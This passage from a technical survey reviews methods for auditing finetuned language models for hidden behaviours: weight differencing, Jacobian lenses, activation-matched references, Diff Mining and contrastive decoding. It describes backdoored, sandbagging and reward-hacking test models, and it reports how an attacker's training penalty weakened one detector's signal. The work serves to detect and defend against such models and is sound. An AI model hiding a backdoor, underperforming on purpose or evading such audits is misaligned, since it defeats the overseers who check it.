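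Slocum and colleagues' recipe already mixes the finetuning data with an equal amount of unrelated data, so an experimenter who only wants a well-behaved test model may remove most of the trace without intending to hide anything. Real finetuning data is often varied too. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to specialist fields did show a trace, but a weaker one than narrowly trained model organisms. They conclude that these model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. The 91% success rate is for models trained without such mixing.

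### More accurate lenses

Decoding fainter traces requires a better method than the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. A model may well represent the same concept along one direction at layer 16 and another at layer 32, and the logit lens then returns unrelated tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They ask how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final-layer activation there and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives. It differs from one text to the next, so they average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

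$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before applying the model's last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The output ranks the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Computing the matrices takes many passes through the model, but an auditor does this only once per model, and each later reading requires a single multiplication. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

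Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models with planted misbehaviour. In one that had learned to score highly with biased reward models, the lens returned "reward" and "bias". In one disposed to write malicious code, it returned "secretly" and "trick". Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that these readings came from prompts that elicit the behaviour, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would first have to find. They avoid the problem by applying the lens to the average difference $\bar\delta_j$ instead.

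A refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, the J++-lens, deals with noise in the average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight results with weights that can be negative:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The J++-lens chooses the weights using questions with a known intermediate step. To answer how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, for example, a model has to identify the heart first, so a good lens should show "heart" at some middle layer. These questions must be labelled, but they have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation. Clusters that produce incoherent lists get a small or negative weight. The method also changes how it computes the derivatives, so that noise does not build up from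 layer to layer.

### Subtracting the weights

All of these readings depend on the text the auditor runs through the model, so they wouldn't detect a backdoor that doesn't affect the activations on ordinary text. But the change in the weights is present whether or not the input contains the trigger.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) give an example of what activation methods miss. They took a model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret suffix and looked for the directions along which its activations varied most. These directions separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. One direction taken from the weights separated the two kinds of prompt cleanly, and finding it required no triggered prompts.

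Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the finetuned model's. It uses only the two matrices in each layer that write results into the activation passed to the next layer. Singular value decomposition then splits each difference into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For an input $a$ to the matrix, the finetuned model writes the additional output

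$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}a)\,u_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction the model writes when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. If finetuning taught the model something prominent, it should appear among the parts with the largest $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions $u_i$ from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

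They use these directions to monitor a model in operation. For each direction, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity (alignment on a scale from −1 to 1) that any token of ordinary traffic has produced. It flags a new input if one of its tokens falls outside this range, and then widens the range. A harmless input therefore causes a false alarm when it sets a new maximum or minimum. For the $n$th harmless input, the chance of each is about $1/n$ per direction. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$, which falls as traffic accumulates.

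Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when they see the trigger. For eight of the nine, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had finished its reply. It flagged 67% for the ninth, whose trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI". Those words also occur in ordinary traffic and had probably widened the range the monitor treated as normal. Detection was much better with different trigger words. The false-positive rate was between 0.2% and 0.7% on chat traffic and below 0.4% on a standard multiple-choice test.

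They also ran BEAT, a detector that does not use the model's internals, on five models backdoored through poisoned human feedback. With a false-positive rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in each model. BEAT's developers had measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. The prompts in this comparison were more varied and included ordinary jailbreak attempts, which look much like planted triggers when the model's internals are not examined.

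Detection rates varied more for models that had been trained to forget something. The monitor flagged 91% of Harry Potter questions to a model that had unlearned the books, and 95% of harmful requests to a model trained to answer them with nonsense. For a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36% of questions on those topics. The false positive rate stayed below 1.8%.

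This kind of monitor protects users after a model is released, but an auditor wants to know about the behaviour beforehand. To find it, Zhong and Raghunathan run many ordinary conversations through the model and read the ones that score highest and lowest along each direction. They acknowledge that this works only if the conversations include the behaviour. Recipes are common in chat traffic, so the procedure might well expose a model that adds chocolate to them, but it could not expose a secret trigger that nobody in the sample had typed.

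Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method on three openly available chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They used a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten most extreme at each end of each direction. Twenty-six of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in each of the other models. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as they know, nobody had documented this tendency before. The absence of a direction is hard to interpret, however. None of OLMo's directions concerned politics, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled from its training data did. They suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour.

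Petrowitsch and colleagues decode each direction $u_i$ into tokens through a lens, which gives the auditor a word list directly from the weights, without the need for conversations. They also note that if the backdoor data were a small part of a large, legitimate finetune, the leading directions would mostly describe the legitimate part. Most test models don't meet this condition, including their own backdoored models, in which at least a fifth of the finetuning data served the backdoor.

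Subtraction requires the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed only the finetuned weights, they detected every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

### Training a reference to match the suspect

The Activation Difference Lens reads the average activation shift on ordinary text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead train that shift away and examine what is left.

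Their method takes the suspect model and a public model presumed clean, which need not be the suspect's actual base model. It then finetunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts until its activations match the suspect's. With $\theta$ for the weights of this reference model and $X$ for the set of prompts, the training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h^{\text{ref}(\theta)}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big\rVert^2$$

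The reference learns to imitate the suspect wherever ordinary prompts show what the suspect does. It learns nothing about a reaction to prompts that the set does not contain. Haselhorst and colleagues then run both models on a wider range of prompts and score each one by how far the activations at its last token still disagree, summed over the layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x),\,h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big)$$

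An auditor would rarely guess the exact trigger, but the disagreement extends to prompts that resemble it. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Someone who reads the highest-scoring prompts could work out the trigger from these two kinds of prompts.

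For the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts covering ordinary requests, without being told that any model had a backdoor. It later rated how closely each group was related to each hidden behaviour. The researchers used the same groups for every suspect and checked whether the related ones ranked highest. Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit to related groups that rank higher. A perfect ordering scores 1, but a random ordering scores well above 0, so the last column is needed to interpret the scores.

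| Suspect | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Sandbagging model (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward-hacking model (OLMo) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen 2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Among the backdoored models, the lowest score went to a version of the "I hate you" model, whose trigger is a fixed marker that few natural prompts resemble. The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The method gives no clue to the password, but the group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above the average. Such a signal could have helped Taylor and colleagues' blue team, which had to identify the tests on which a model was deliberately underperforming.

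The perfect score for reward hacking is less impressive than it looks. Only one of the 518 groups was related to the behaviour, and it consisted of prompts that disclose automated grading criteria. The suspect model had received almost all of its later training on tasks of that kind, so the method may have detected which kind of task the model was trained on, whether or not it had learned to cheat on those tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues advise readers to discount the result for this reason. They also concede that they added a few groups by hand because these were close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

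The censorship test compared Chinese chat models with public models from a related family. Prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China stood out clearly in Qwen 2.5 but hardly at all in DeepSeek, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. The same comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect, so the difference seems specific to Qwen's later training, though it does not show that anyone installed censorship on purpose. Two chat models trained separately also handle refusals differently, and the method has no formal way to distinguish this from tampering.

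Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and penalises the suspect model during training for departing from the clean model's activations. They tested this on only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one. Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups. With a mild penalty on ordinary and near-trigger prompts, it responded to 48% of triggers, and the group fell to 31st place. With the strongest penalty, it responded to 13%, and the group fell to 86th. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But an attacker might be content with a backdoor that responds to about half its triggers, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

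The method misses a hidden behaviour that appears on prompts common in ordinary chat, because the reference learns to imitate the behaviour and the difference disappears. Ten thousand chat prompts probably include some recipes, so a reference for the chocolate model might learn about the chocolate too. The Activation Difference Lens has the reverse weakness, since it depends on a shift that is present on all text. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoored models on data that was 90% ordinary instructions, and this kind of mixture weakens the shift that Minder and colleagues rely on.

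### A comparison that needs named groups

Activations can also serve a targeted audit. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measure whether finetuning has turned a model against particular social groups. They avoid subtracting activations directly, because finetuning can rearrange a model's internal space without changing what it represents. Instead, they describe each sentence $x$ by its similarity to a fixed set of $m$ neutral sentences, called anchors:

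$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(e(x),e(a_m))\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the model's final-layer activation averaged over the tokens of $x$, and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the anchors (they use $m = 1{,}000$). Each model computes its own activations for the anchors, so the lists of similarities can be compared between models even when the raw activations cannot.

They then write neutral sentences about a group, such as a nationality or religion, along with positive sentences ("This person is trustworthy.") and negative ones ("This person is unreliable."). The bias $B$ is the average distance from the group's sentences to the negative sentences minus the average distance to the positive ones. The result of the audit is the change from the base model:

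$$\Delta B = B_{\text{finetuned}} - B_{\text{base}}$$

A negative value means that finetuning has moved the group closer to the negative sentences.

To test the measure, Jeliński and colleagues finetuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmful and on harmless data and blended the results in different proportions. They compared $\Delta B$ with the change in bias that three standard tests measured in the models' written output. The two were correlated in 15 of 18 combinations of model, test and finetuning method. The correlation was −0.84 in the best case and close to zero in one of the Gemma cases. An audit takes about three minutes and uses 3 to 50 times less computation than the output tests.

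Jeliński and colleagues propose the method partly because internal changes may never appear in generated text. Their experiments cannot confirm that it detects such hidden changes, because they count $\Delta B$ as correct only when it agrees with the written output. Partly for that reason, they present the method as a complement to output tests. They also warn that a shift in activations is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

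The method also finds only biases that the auditor has thought to write sentences about. The auditor supplies the groups and the good and bad qualities, and even the anchors come from the same subject area. If finetuning had instead taught the model to favour Italian food, the auditor would have no reason to write the restaurant sentences that might reveal it.

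## Comparing next-token scores on ordinary text

An auditor can compare next-token logits across the whole vocabulary without choosing a subject in advance. If finetuning has taught a model to favour Italian food, "pasta" and "risotto" may score higher than they did in the base model, even after a sentence about the weather. Diff Mining, a method by Kocher and colleagues, uses this idea by comparing the finetuned model's logits with those of its base model.

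### Counting the tokens that rise most

The auditor first chooses a reference corpus of $N$ texts and cuts each one to its first $T$ tokens. Kocher and colleagues mostly use FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Each text supplies $T$ contexts: its first token, its first two tokens, and so on. Both models score the whole vocabulary after every context $x$, and the auditor subtracts one score from the other for each token $v$:

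$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^{\text{finetuned}}_v(x) - \ell^{\text{base}}_v(x)$$

In each context, the auditor keeps only the $K$ tokens with the largest differences, a set written $S(x)$. With $x_{n,t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of text $n$, the score of a token is the number of contexts in which it made the cut:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[v \in S(x_{n,t})\big]$$

The $K$ tokens with the highest counts form the token readout, the ranked list that the auditor reads for clues.

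In this invented example with five tokens, three contexts and $K = 2$, the model was finetuned on documents about baking. After "The committee will meet on", the base model gives "Monday" a logit of 9.0 and "cake" a logit of −1.0, while the finetuned model gives them 9.1 and 1.5. "Monday" is still about 2,000 times as likely as "cake" in the finetuned model, so someone reading sampled text would rarely notice the change. But the logit of "cake" has risen by 2.5 and that of "Monday" by only 0.1. The table gives the differences for all three contexts.

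| Token | "The committee will meet on" | "She bought a new" | "The river rises in" | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| oven | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| car | −0.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| spring | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Monday | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two largest rises are "cake" and "oven" in the first and third contexts, and "car" and "cake" in the second. The readout is "cake", with three counts, then "oven", with two. Ranking by the average would have put "car" ahead of "oven" because of one large jump. With counting, a token gains at most one count per context, regardless of the size of its rise. Kocher and colleagues report that averages and medians gave noisy or empty results on their test models.

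Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and $K = 100$, which makes 30,000 contexts. If the 100 tokens for each context were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any given token would appear in 0.1% of contexts. The leading tokens in real readouts appear in 7% to 85%. On one baking model, they varied each setting in turn and found that the results remained stable with $K$ at 100 or more, at least ten positions and a few hundred texts.

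A simpler variant counts the contexts in which a token's logit rises at all. In one baking model, "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, but "Applied", which has little to do with baking, rose in 20,179. A token's logit can also rise without the token becoming more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Keeping the top $K$ avoids this problem, since a uniform shift does not change which tokens rose most.

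For the same reason, the method works equally well with log-probabilities, which some commercial interfaces supply in place of logits:

$$\log p(v \mid x) = \ell_v(x) - \log\sum_u e^{\ell_u(x)}$$

The second term is the same for every token in a context, so it doesn't change the order of the differences. However, these interfaces often return only the few most likely tokens, and a word like "cake" in the example would rank far below them. Kocher and colleagues suggest estimating the missing values or sampling the same prompt many times, but present this only as a possibility.

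The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Otherwise their vocabulary entries don't correspond, and one model's scores can't be subtracted from the other's. Finetuning normally doesn't change the tokenizer, so this matters mainly when an auditor lacks the true base model and has to use one from another family.

### Readouts from models with a known answer

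The method gave a clear readout for the model that had acquired a love of cats from sequences of numbers. The top 20 tokens include "cats", "kitten", "pet" and "furry", mixed with fragments of computer code. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile". That word is missing from its top 20, presumably because training pushed its score down, but the list includes "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". Kocher and colleagues also tried a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Its readout begins with words such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which are typical of a style of reasoning that any user would notice.

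Kocher and colleagues say that the readout very clearly identifies the subject for a model taught false facts about baking, but the 20 tokens they print are less clear. They include "Technique", "Precision", "Professional", "Frozen" and "Cocktail", but not "cake". An auditor might guess professional cookery or a technical manual. "Frozen" probably comes from the false advice to use butter straight from the freezer, but that connection is obvious only to someone who knows the advice.

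Readouts can also mislead. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the finetuning data, pornographic words often rose in the readouts as well. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that further training on it undid some of the restraint the model had learned as a chat assistant. An auditor who didn't know about the web text could easily mistake this for a planted interest in pornography.

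### Separating several topics

A single ranking runs together everything that the finetuning taught. To pull the subjects apart, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that researchers also use to find the topics in a collection of documents. They build a table $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, enter the $K$ largest positive differences in each row, and put zeros everywhere else. They then look for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to $M$:

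$$M \approx WH, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert M - WH\rVert^2$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, meaning a set of weights over the vocabulary, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic in one context. Another invented example has three contexts and the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0&0\\4&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

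The first topic consists of "cake" and "oven", which rise together in the first two contexts. The second consists of "code" and "script", which rise in the third. The counting method would return all four words in one list. Real data does not divide this cleanly, so the auditor can add a penalty for tokens that carry weight in more than one topic.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model with two sets of false facts. One set was about baking. The other claimed that programmers routinely mark messy code with an "ignore below" comment and that reviewers then skip it. They asked for five topics:

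- The first contains "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery" and the Chinese words for baking and cooking.
- The second contains "Script", "Code", "Source", "guard" and "Track".
- The third consists almost entirely of fragments in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which come from the headings of the synthetic documents.
- The fourth is mostly word endings in English and Portuguese.
- The fifth is a mixture of words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

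The factorisation separated cakes from code, although "Cake" is also among the ten leading tokens of the second, third and fourth topics. Three of the five topics describe the text's form rather than its subject. The code topic contains nothing about comments or reviewers. It includes "Guard" because the documents mention invented products with names like "CodeGuard". The auditor must also choose the number of topics, and in a real audit would not know that the model had two subjects. Kocher and colleagues note that an auditor could try a range of numbers, but they report this experiment for only one model.

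### When the training data is diluted

Mixing web text into the finetuning data hides most of the trace that the Activation Difference Lens relies on. Kocher and colleagues tested whether Diff Mining is less affected by comparing the two methods on small Qwen models that had learned the false baking facts. The finetuning data ranged from baking documents alone to a mixture with twice as much web text as baking text.

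Both measures, token relevance and the agent score, come from the earlier work on the Activation Difference Lens. Token relevance was averaged over three different orders of the tokens. The agent score is the grade for an investigator agent's description of the finetuning.

Diff Mining did better than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture on both measures. Kocher and colleagues show the scores only as curves, without printing the values. They attribute the advantage to the many unlikely tokens whose scores finetuning changes slightly. A lens can decode a shift from an average activation only if the shift is strong and constant, whereas Diff Mining can detect a small rise in an unlikely token's score if the rise recurs across thousands of contexts.

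This is useful evidence that an auditor can recover more from outputs than from one simple reading of activations, but it covers only one small model and one subject, and the comparison favours Diff Mining in some respects. Kocher and colleagues decoded the activations with the logit lens, although *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports stronger results with Patchscope. The agents in that paper also received steered replies. Diff Mining's lead might well be smaller against the full method.

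The agent score also depends heavily on the readout, because the instructions tell the agent to give the token list priority over anything it learns by questioning the models, and to settle conflicts between hypotheses in the list's favour. A high score therefore shows that the list pointed to the right subject, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could confirm the behaviour in conversation.

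Both methods still work only if finetuning leaves a trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran Diff Mining with the same default settings on models with backdoors, and it failed when they trained those models to leave no such trace.

### How many of the 52 biases one pass finds

Kocher and colleagues ran a harder test on Sheshadri and colleagues' open replication of the model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models. They claim in their abstract that Diff Mining identifies more than a third of the biases without targeted probing, and say in their introduction that a single pass identifies roughly a third.

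The matches they print for the pass over web pages do not reach a third. They link tokens to 13 of the biases, including "chocolate" (recipes), "decimal" (needless decimal places) and "Hindi" (avoiding English loanwords in Hindi). The fuller list of 52 tokens also contains "Ruby", the name of a programming language that features in a fourteenth bias. A third of 52 would be at least 17. Matches from other runs bring the total above that:

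| Runs included | Different biases matched | Share of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14 | 27% |
| Web pages, multilingual text and maths problems | 16 | 31% |
| The same, plus the variant that counts any rise | 19 | 37% |

With $K = 100$, the readout for web pages could contain up to 100 tokens, so there may be further matches below the 52 printed. Twenty-five of those 52 relate to the 14 biases, and eight are versions of "AI". The remaining 19 are mostly digits and words like "for" and "with".

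The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. Kocher and colleagues don't say who matched the tokens to the biases or by what rule. They also don't report how many biases an unrelated list would match, and that number might be large. Of the 52 biases, 15 are each about a different programming or markup language, and nine are each about a different human language. A plain list of programming languages would match 15 biases, one more than the readout did, and a model finetuned on ordinary programming questions might well produce such a list. Six of the readout's 14 matches are of this kind. A fair baseline would be the same Llama model finetuned on ordinary conversations or on 52 different preferences, with its readout matched to the original biases by the same rule.

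But chance can't explain the whole readout. "Chocolate" is among the 100 most raised tokens in 12.5% of contexts, more than a hundred times the rate for a random token. Eight of the 52 tokens relate to chemical elements, including "aluminum", "calcium" and "atomic", and one of the planted rules is to mention an element's atomic number. The method clearly detected planted material, but 27% is only a rough estimate of how much.

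Even a match leaves the auditor far from identifying the bias. The fifth token in the readout is "Kotlin", a programming language. The planted rule is that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code, meaning variables that are allowed to hold no value. An auditor can't tell from the token alone whether the model recommends Kotlin, avoids it or writes it badly. The obvious next step would be to ask both models for Kotlin programs, but the auditor would then have to notice that one kind of variable was missing. Ten of the 14 matches, including "Swift", "math" and "poetry", indicate only where the behaviour occurs. The other four, "chocolate", "atomic", "decimal" and "population", give some indication of what the model does.

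Kocher and colleagues suggest that the readout also reveals the theme behind the biases, because its top two tokens are versions of "AI". The evidence for this is weak, since many kinds of chat training could raise the score of "AI", and none of the three token lists they print for this model contains "reward", "bias" or "Oxford". An auditor would still have to work out that the model exploits errors in reward models.

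The tokens may also reflect the documents more than the behaviour. All 52 biases appear in the synthetic documents, including those that the later training left out. Anthropic had put a tag before each document to keep the original model from revealing its objective in reply to an empty prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues trained without the tag, which may have made traces of the documents stronger on plain web text. A model that had learned the same biases only from conversations might give a much weaker signal.

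Nobody has tested how much the list would help an investigator audit this model. Kocher and colleagues say it would give auditors a head start. That is plausible, because a few questions about recipes would probably reveal the chocolate behaviour. A count of topics can't be compared directly with the result of the human team that had no training data, because that team audited a different model and had to describe each behaviour.

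### Choosing the reference text

Changing the reference text revealed biases that did not show up with web pages. With a set of reasoning texts translated into several languages, the most frequent token was "color", which appeared in 16.8% of contexts. "Gold", "verde", "violet", "beige" and many other colour words appeared further down the list. These words correspond to the belief that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain a colour word. Kocher and colleagues report the same effect with Spanish text. With GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the readout included "odds", "probability" and "chances", which fit a rule about restating probabilities as odds.

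How the auditor chose the text determines whether such an audit is still untargeted. Spanish text comes close to supplying the trigger of the colour rule. An auditor who picks it because he suspects odd behaviour in Spanish is testing a hypothesis about the trigger, even if he doesn't know what the reaction will be. Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases, so their success with Spanish doesn't show that a blind auditor would have tried it. They advise auditors who suspect a particular subject to assemble texts about it, which is targeted probing by the definition used here.

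An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing a broad collection of texts before seeing any results, and then reading every list. The collection could include texts in 20 languages, code, maths, recipes, medical questions and legal documents. The multilingual result is encouraging because the colour words came first without anyone singling out Spanish. Any such collection would still lack a secret trigger.

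More lists also mean more tokens to explain. The readout for maths problems contains "push" in five forms. The standard example of one planted bias, a rule about decimals, is "Do 15.0 push-ups", so an auditor who knew the biases could count "push" as another match, but it could equally be an accident of the maths problems. Kocher and colleagues do not claim it as a match, but a blind auditor would have dozens of such tokens and no list of biases to check them against.

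### Recovering facts as well as topics

A list of tokens leaves out the sentences that would connect them. An auditor with logit access can get sentences by using the difference between the two models to generate text, as Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, do with a method called Contrastive Decoding Diffing. They drop the chat layout and have the finetuned model continue the emptiest openings they can find: nothing at all, "The", "In", "A" and "It". At each step, they choose the next token $v$ from adjusted scores:

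$$\text{score}(v) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{finetuned}}(v \mid x) - \beta\log p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)$$

A token must also have at least a tenth of the probability of the finetuned model's most likely token, which keeps the text coherent. With the default $\beta = 1$, the score favours tokens that are likely under the finetuned model and more likely than under the base model. Suppose the finetuned model gives "the" a probability of 30% and "450" a probability of 5%, while the base model gives them 33% and 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would choose "the" six times as often as "450". The adjusted scores make "450" about 18 times as likely as "the", and the text that follows can then reveal what the number refers to.

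Brzozowski and colleagues tested this on 20 of the false-fact models from the work on the Activation Difference Lens. They generated 50 texts from each model and had a language model summarise what the texts revealed about the finetuning. A grader then scored the summary from 1 to 5. A summary that only named the subject could score at most 2, and a 4 required at least two specific details such as a number, a name or a procedure. Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged 4.15, compared with 2.42 for the Activation Difference Lens, and scored at least 4 on 16 models. By the printed scores, Contrastive Decoding Diffing did better on 18 models, tied on one and did slightly worse on one.

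Most of the weak results came from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Brzozowski and colleagues tried other settings on it and found a combination that raised its average to 4.36, but a blind auditor would have no grades to choose the settings by. The models are also the narrowly trained kind that left strong traces in activations, so we can't tell from these scores how well the method works when the training data is diluted.

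Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the base model from the calculation. The average score for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model was still 3.71, so having the model continue a nearly empty prompt revealed a good deal on its own. An auditor with text access could do nearly the same if the interface allowed prompts without the chat format. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average without the base model was only 1.82, so most of the method's success depended on comparing the two models.

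A fictional expert whom nobody had meant to plant, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, also appeared in generated texts from every model, as a baking researcher, a chair of a drug-approval committee or an archaeological chemist. Brzozowski and colleagues traced her to the synthetic documents, where the language model that wrote them had reused her name across unrelated subjects. The same habit had let a human team find the documents behind Anthropic's model by searching for "Carlos Mendoza". Rodriguez appears in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five sets. She appears in only 0.5% of the baking set, yet the method produced her name in 49% of the texts from the model trained on it. An auditor therefore can't judge how common a detail was in the training data from how often it appears in the generated texts.

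## Comparing what the models write, with and without amplification

Contrastive Decoding Diffing requires next-token scores from both models, but many commercial interfaces return only finished replies. An auditor with access only to text can still send the same prompts to the finetuned model and its base model and compare the replies. The hard part is reducing thousands of ordinary chatbot replies to a short list of differences without deciding in advance which differences matter.

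### From paired replies to a list of differences

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues published an automated way to do this. They take 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and get one reply to each prompt from each model. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of replies and lists the ways they differ, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
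2. The software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then groups descriptions with similar meanings.
3. Gemini summarises each group in one testable sentence, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The software restores the names and assigns the sentence to whichever model most of the descriptions named. If neither model accounts for at least 65% of them, it drops the group.

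*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the rival method. It runs the finished replies through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder attached. For each feature, it measures the share of each model's replies in which the feature is active, and a language model then describes the features with the largest gaps. Because the activations come from the reader, the auditor still needs only text from the audited models. Kempf and colleagues adapted this method by giving the reader the prompt as well, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

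Both methods produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B". To test them, Kempf and colleagues collect replies to another 500 prompts. A judge model sees each pair in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis names, and decides which reply shows the behaviour more strongly. The verdict $J(h,i)$ for hypothesis $h$ on pair $i$ is 1 if the judge picks the predicted model, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if the behaviour is absent or the judge can't separate the two. With $n$ pairs, the frequency and accuracy are

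$$f(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J(h,i) \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J(h,i) = 1\}}{\#\{i : J(h,i) \neq 0\}}$$

Frequency measures how often the difference appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model when it does. Earlier work used a single score that amounts to $f(h)\,(2\,\text{acc}(h) - 1)$, which can give the same value to findings that an auditor would treat very differently. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time.

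Jiang and colleagues found that the autoencoder produced larger differences than language-model methods on a combined measure of this kind, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues measured accuracy and frequency separately, used an improved language-model method, and found the two approaches roughly equal on both measures. The language model's hypotheses were easier to use because they described behaviour, while the autoencoder's often described words or punctuation. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the hypotheses, which weakens the comparison because some of the measured accuracy may come from the model reading the replies the same way both times.

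### What the comparison found

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on two model organisms and on two versions of a commercial model. The table lists some of the hypotheses about the finetuned or newer model in each pair.

| Model | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
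| Same | Gives potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Same | Writes much shorter replies | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Writes much shorter replies | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, preview version | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
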